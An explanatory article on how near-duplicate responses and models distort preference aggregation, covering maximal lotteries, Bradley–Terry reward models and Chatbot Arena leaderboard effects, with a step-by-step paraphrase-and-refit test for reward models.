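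An exact copy of A shares A's 50% and leaves B and C unchanged. But if the copy is only approximate, and annotators prefer it to A by 50.1% to 49.9% while otherwise treating the two alike, it gets the whole 50% and A gets nothing. The pair's total stays the same here, but the probability of a single response can jump however similar the two are. Halpern and colleagues note that maximal lotteries are robust to exact clones but not to approximate ones.

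In the colour experiment, a policy trained to approximate the maximal lottery named blue almost every time, with or without green. The comparison with RLHF slightly favours this method, because it took the share of people who preferred each colour directly from the data, while the RLHF policy relied on a trained reward model.

Lotteries can also be sensitive to who the annotators are, as *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows for rankings of language models. If 5% of the annotators in the worked example switch from the ranking B, C, A to A, B, C, the probability of B falls from 20% to 10%. That paper proposes a version of the lottery that protects against the worst case over a range of plausible annotator populations.

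### Near-identical models on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, lets anyone submit a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model and, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. Companies often enter several versions of a model, so the leaderboard contains many near-duplicates.

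Votes between related models do depart from Bradley–Terry. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million Arena votes and compares how decisive they are with what the scores predict:

| Models compared | Decisiveness relative to Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 |

If these factors multiply the log-odds, a new version that should beat the old one 60% of the time wins about 64% of the time. Psychologists found the same pattern with figures and gambles in the 1960s, and nested logit predicts it. A factor of 1.37 would correspond to k = 0.73.

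A correction with four to six parameters removed about half of the error in the odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction predicted new votes better, mainly because it handled ties better.

The same work also had language models choose among three answers, two of them nearly identical. Adding the near-copy raised the log-odds of the unrelated answer against the original by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), whereas a perfect duplicate would raise them by 0.69. The effect was smaller within single prompts, so part of the 0.10 may come from combining prompts that favour different answers.

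Copies can change one model's rank more than they change the overall order. In partly simulated tests on Arena data, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) finds that entering one clone could raise some models by about eight places on average on the boards for expert prompts, coding and longer conversations. The gains were much smaller on the main text board. The models that gained most had scores close to many others, so a small increase moved them past several rivals. The very best and very worst models gained little.

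Luck gives companies another reason to enter copies. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers secretly entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model that handles text and images. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points each, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With errors of that size, a company that enters two identical copies and publishes only the better score gains about 6 points on average.

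Researchers have designed several ratings that reduce the effect of copies. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a version of Bradley–Terry that smooths scores over similar prompts and answers, so each additional comparison in a cluster has less effect. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) uses game theory to build a rating that exact copies don't affect. Earlier ratings with this property worked only for games between two players with opposite interests.

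These ratings can also depend on how often each prompt appears. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rating should ignore redundant prompts as well as redundant models, and acknowledges that this conflicts with the spirit of voting. If a thousand people independently ask for help with the same programming error, a voting theorist would want to count all thousand votes. But counting them all would be a mistake if one company had submitted the prompt a thousand times to help its own model, and we can't tell which happened from the text of the prompts.

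### Adding paraphrases and refitting

A developer can test a reward model for this problem by adding paraphrases to the comparison data and checking whether the scores of other responses change.

1. Fit the reward model to the original comparisons several times, with different random seeds and resampled data. This shows how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Choose one kind of response and write paraphrases of it. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test whether each paraphrase has the same meaning and quality as the original.
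3. Copy the comparisons that involve the original, put a paraphrase in its place and keep the recorded choice. Add some comparisons between originals and paraphrases, split evenly.
4. Refit with the same settings. Compare the differences between the scores of the other responses, because adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score changes nothing.
5. As a control, copy the same number of comparisons at random from the whole data set, without paraphrasing, and refit again.

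In the worked example, the gap between B and C falls from 0.34 to 0 when the developer copies A. A developer who looked only at A would miss most of the change. The developer should repeat the test with other kinds of response, since copying B or C has different effects.

The baseline in the first step matters because small changes in the data can reorder close competitors. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing very few votes can change which language models lead a ranking. A change of leader after adding paraphrases is therefore weak evidence unless the scores move more than they do in the baseline.

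Reusing the recorded choices avoids collecting more data, but it assumes that people would judge the paraphrase exactly as they judged the original. Collecting new choices tests that assumption. If the two fits use separate choices, the developer would need roughly 300 comparisons of each pair in each fit to detect the change in the gap between B and C 80% of the time.

Before refitting, the developer can predict which scores will move by comparing how often each response beat the one to be copied with how often it was predicted to. Scores should rise for responses that beat it more often than predicted and fall for those that beat it less often. If the scores move in another direction, the wording of the paraphrases may be affecting the network's output. Finally, the developer can divide the original's weight among the original and its paraphrases. If the other scores then return to their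 old values, the extra copies caused the change.
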